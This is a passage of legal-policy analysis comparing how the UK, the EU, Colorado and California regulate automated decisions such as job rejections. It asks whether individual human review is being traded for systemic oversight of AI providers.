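The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. An employer no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific law to let software make significant decisions alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data. But it must still tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask and allow them to contest the result. The British government argued that the change would help organisations use automation and support economic growth. The UK had no general law regulating model providers when Parliament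 passed the Act, so the government could hardly have cited provider oversight as a justification.

An applicant in Manchester has therefore lost some protection against automated rejection but kept the right to have a person reconsider it. The employer can now automate the decision first and involve a person only when somebody objects. This makes protection depend more on applicants knowing and using their rights, and many do not.

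The EU's proposed amendment of Article 22 is similar but more modest. It would loosen the contract exception but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. The Commission justified it on grounds of legal certainty and simplification. It did not argue that the AI Act had made individual review unnecessary, although a critic could fairly say that the Act makes the loosening easier to defend.

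Colorado gave up much of its systemic oversight of AI and kept most of the individual rights, which is nearly the opposite of replacing individual review with advance oversight. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to manage risks and carry out impact assessments. It also gave people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses complained about the burden, and the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations after an adverse decision and a qualified right to human review.

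Elsewhere, some people are gaining review rights. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of other important decisions that software makes or supports. The directive goes further than Article 22 and protects drivers like those who complained about Uber. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions, including in hiring, unless the company offers an appeal to a human. Companies must comply from January 2027.

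Replacing review with oversight is therefore mostly a proposal by scholars such as Huq and Green, not a goal of these legislators. Applicants can still lose protection even if no one intends to trade review for oversight. If the EU loosens Article 22 before December 2027, employers will find it easier to reject applicants automatically while the AI Act's main requirements for the software they use are not yet in force.
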